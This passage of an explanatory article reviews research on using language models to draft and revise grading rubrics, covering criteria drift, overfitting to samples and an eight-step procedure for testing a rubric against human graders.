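The psychology lecturer recognized the problem with "flawless" from experience. Even experienced graders often don't know what they want until they see the answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In its study, nine people who build software with language models tested a tool for checking AI output, in this case lists of well-known people and things mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants had to grade some of the output before they could work out the criteria they needed for grading it.

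Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns.

Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault usually improves a rubric. Relaxing a criterion needs more care, because it may correct an unrealistic standard or just lower the standard to what the answers achieve. Either change can be unfair to students whose work the teacher has already graded, unless the teacher regrades it. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which repeated the original mistake.

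The paper compares this to teachers who update a rubric as they find common errors, and argues that criteria may never settle completely. For a large class, part of the reason is simple probability. If a share q of students answer in a way that the teacher didn't expect, a random sample of n answers includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 5% of students take an approach, a random sample of 20 answers has a 64% chance of including it, and a sample of 45 has a 90% chance. Teachers will therefore see some approaches for the first time during full grading.

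Experts and models also add different criteria after seeing AI-written answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, experts often added criteria in response to errors and omissions, while models mostly turned features of the answers into criteria. After one answer recommended risky diets, a dietitian added a criterion against them, but the models that had seen the same answer did not. When the prompt asked for an algebra hint, a mathematics teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, while a model added a criterion for a breakdown of the next steps.

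A model that revises a rubric from ungraded student answers could likewise turn a common mistake into a requirement. These models were from 2024 and had very short prompts, so newer ones may be more critical. Seeing the answers also influenced the experts, who then paid more attention to format. Teachers can check changes to the rubric against a list of objectives written before grading.

### Revising a rubric from student answers

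In *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) had a model revise rubrics in rounds. In each round, people graded a small sample of answers and gave reasons, and the model used both to rewrite the rubric. The researchers chose the samples either at random or to match the score distribution of the whole class, which they estimated from an initial grading by the model.

They tested this on six questions from an operating systems course in Hong Kong. Three teaching assistants had graded all 40 answers to each question. The table shows the model's average error in points, measured against the assistants' average grade.

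| Question | Reference answer only | Assistants' rubric | Revised, random sample | Revised, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.97 | 4.51 | 4.42 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.95 | 5.70 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 5.45 | 4.78 | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 10.90 | 9.62 | 6.05 | 6.03 |
| 6 | 9.22 | 10.55 | 9.62 | 8.72 |

With the matched samples, the revised rubric had a smaller error than the assistants' rubric on all six questions, although the gain on the second and third was tiny. On six simpler computer science questions from another collection, however, the model graded worse with the generated rubric than with the reference answer alone on five of the six. On one of them, the error rose from 0.78 points to 1.67. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough knowledge to judge answers to simple questions, and that the detailed rules interfered with its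 grading.

Part of the improvement in the operating systems course may come from fitting the rubric to the sample. For example, if the strong answers in a sample all contain the word "gravity", the model might add a rule that requires it. That rule would work on the sample but wrongly fail a later student who writes that the cloud's own mass pulls it together. Only testing on new answers can reveal this problem, and the main text of the paper doesn't describe a separate set of answers for the final test.

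Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose ten versions of a rubric are equally good, and each leads to the right grade for 70% of answers. On a sample of 20 answers, each version gets 14 right on average, but some do better by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten should get 17 right, or 85%. On new answers, it will average 70% again. Real versions of one rubric make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

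In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by dividing the essays into three sets. A model graded ten essays at a time from a set of 100, compared its scores with the human ones and rewrote the rubric. The program kept a new version only if it improved agreement with the human scores on another 100 essays. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the best version on essays not used in the revision.

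Revising the rubrics improved the results of four out of five models on one essay task and two out of five on TOEFL essays. In one set of results for the first task, revising the official human rubric raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.26 to 0.46. Revising a one-sentence rubric that asked for a rating from 1 to 6 raised kappa from 0.17 to 0.48. On the TOEFL essays, revising the human rubric lowered kappa from 0.58 to 0.56.

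This method needs 200 graded essays, which few teachers have for a new assignment. It also improves only agreement with the human scores. If the graders favored long essays, the revised rubric may too, and testing it on a separate set of essays scored by the same people won't reveal that bias.

### A procedure for testing a draft

The steps below combine these findings. Researchers have studied several of them separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence in a course.

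1. The instructor writes down the objectives and a reference answer before asking for a draft. This step has the strongest support, because the models tested by Krumdick and colleagues graded much better with a correct reference answer. Szychowiak and colleagues suggest going further and having experts write the assessment grid before a model writes the rest of the station.

2. The model drafts the rubric from this material. If the instructor has rubrics for similar questions, the prompt should include them, since Dhole and Agichtein found that such examples help.

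3. The instructor removes criteria that don't serve an objective, adds missing ones and sets the points. *Who Validates the Validators?* offers some evidence for this from AI-written product descriptions. Four checks based on criteria that people had chosen caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine from a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On a second task, the two methods did equally well. Models can do some of this editing themselves. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that adds and prunes criteria automatically, and a second round brought its rubrics closer to experts', but these were for judging AI answers.

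4. The instructor picks two separate samples of student answers, one for revising the rubric and one for testing it. Both should include weak, average and strong work. The results of Xie and colleagues support choosing answers across the range of scores, and Harada and colleagues show how to keep the test separate.

5. Two people and the model grade the first sample independently, using the same rubric and the same graded examples. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), for instance, the human graders and Claude Fable 5.1 received the same two example essays, with suggested scores and reasons. The people should save their grades before they discuss them, as two educators did in *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*. Otherwise nobody can tell how far they disagreed at first.

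6. The graders examine each disagreement and revise the rubric where it caused the problem. Cyr, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Developing, evaluating and validating a scoring rubric for written case reports*, show that revision can help human graders. Five faculty members scored 83 medical students' papers, and they agreed more closely with the revised rubric than with the original.

7. All three grade the second sample with the revised rubric. The instructor compares the model's errors with the gap between the two people, using a margin chosen in advance, as in an equivalence test. If the rubric fails and needs more changes, the next test requires new answers.

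8. The instructor fixes the rubric, the prompt and the model version before full grading, then checks a random sample of the grades by hand. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a similar process in an experiment with AI-graded tasks. The researchers developed the rubrics during a pilot, compared the AI's scores with manual scores for a random sample, and had an independent researcher set up a second AI grading procedure for comparison. If the check reveals a serious fault, the instructor has to correct the rubric and regrade everyone.

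Using a model to find suspicious grades is a weak substitute for checking by hand. When Xie and colleagues deliberately altered some grades and had a model look for them, its accuracy was between 62% and 77%, even with their improved method. Sapkota and Murshed propose a similar automatic audit, followed by the instructor's review, but they tested only the model's grading.

### Examining disagreements answer by answer

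Averages aren't enough for the sixth step. In an invented example, the question is how a cloud of gas turns into a star and planets, and the draft rubric requires the word "gravity" for all 3 points.

| Answer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Model | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Its own mass pulls it together" | 3 | 3 | 2 | The rule requires a particular word | Accept equivalent explanations |
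| Mentions gravity but omits the disk | 2 | 1 | 2 | No rule for a missing disk | Decide what the disk is worth |
| Long, confident and mostly wrong | 1 | 1 | 3 | The model misjudged the answer | Check other long answers |
| Mentions gravity, but has the planets form first | 2 | 2 | 1 | The model deducted twice for one mistake | Merge the overlapping criteria |
| **Average** | **2.00** | **1.75** | **2.00** | | |

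The model's average grade equals the first person's, but they agree on only one of the four answers. The two people disagree on that answer, so the instructor has to decide what the rubric should reward. Rewording the rubric probably won't correct the model's third grade, because the model misjudged the science.

The graders should also check the reasons behind some matching grades, because the reasons can be wrong, as they were for the answer about telescopes in the Arizona study.

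### How much testing is worthwhile

No study has measured how much testing each kind of assignment needs, so teachers have to use their judgment. For practice work that gets only comments, the first three steps and a quick trial on a few answers are probably enough, because a bad comment does less harm than a bad grade, especially if students can question it. When grades count towards a course, it makes sense to follow the whole procedure.

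The time needed to test a rubric depends mostly on the sample size. If grading an answer takes five minutes, two people who each grade two samples of 20 answers spend almost seven hours in total. In a course with 700 students, that is little compared with the 58 hours it takes to grade every answer once. But a teacher could grade a class of 60 in five hours, so the test saves time there only if the teacher reuses the rubric. In a small class, it's simpler to edit the draft, grade all the answers by hand and go back to the early ones if the criteria change.

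A test with 20 answers can detect only large problems. If the differences vary as much as they did in the Arizona grades, it could support a margin of about 12 points out of 100, which might be acceptable for weekly homework but not for a final exam. A margin of 5 points would require about 110 answers, and grading that test sample alone would take the two people around 18 hours in total.

Testing a rubric may not be enough for an exam that decides a degree or a license, because a rubric can be accurate on average and still misgrade individual students. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* advises against relying on model-written criteria alone in high-stakes evaluation. Instructors can still start from a model's draft, but people should grade at least the answers near the pass mark, where a few points change the result.
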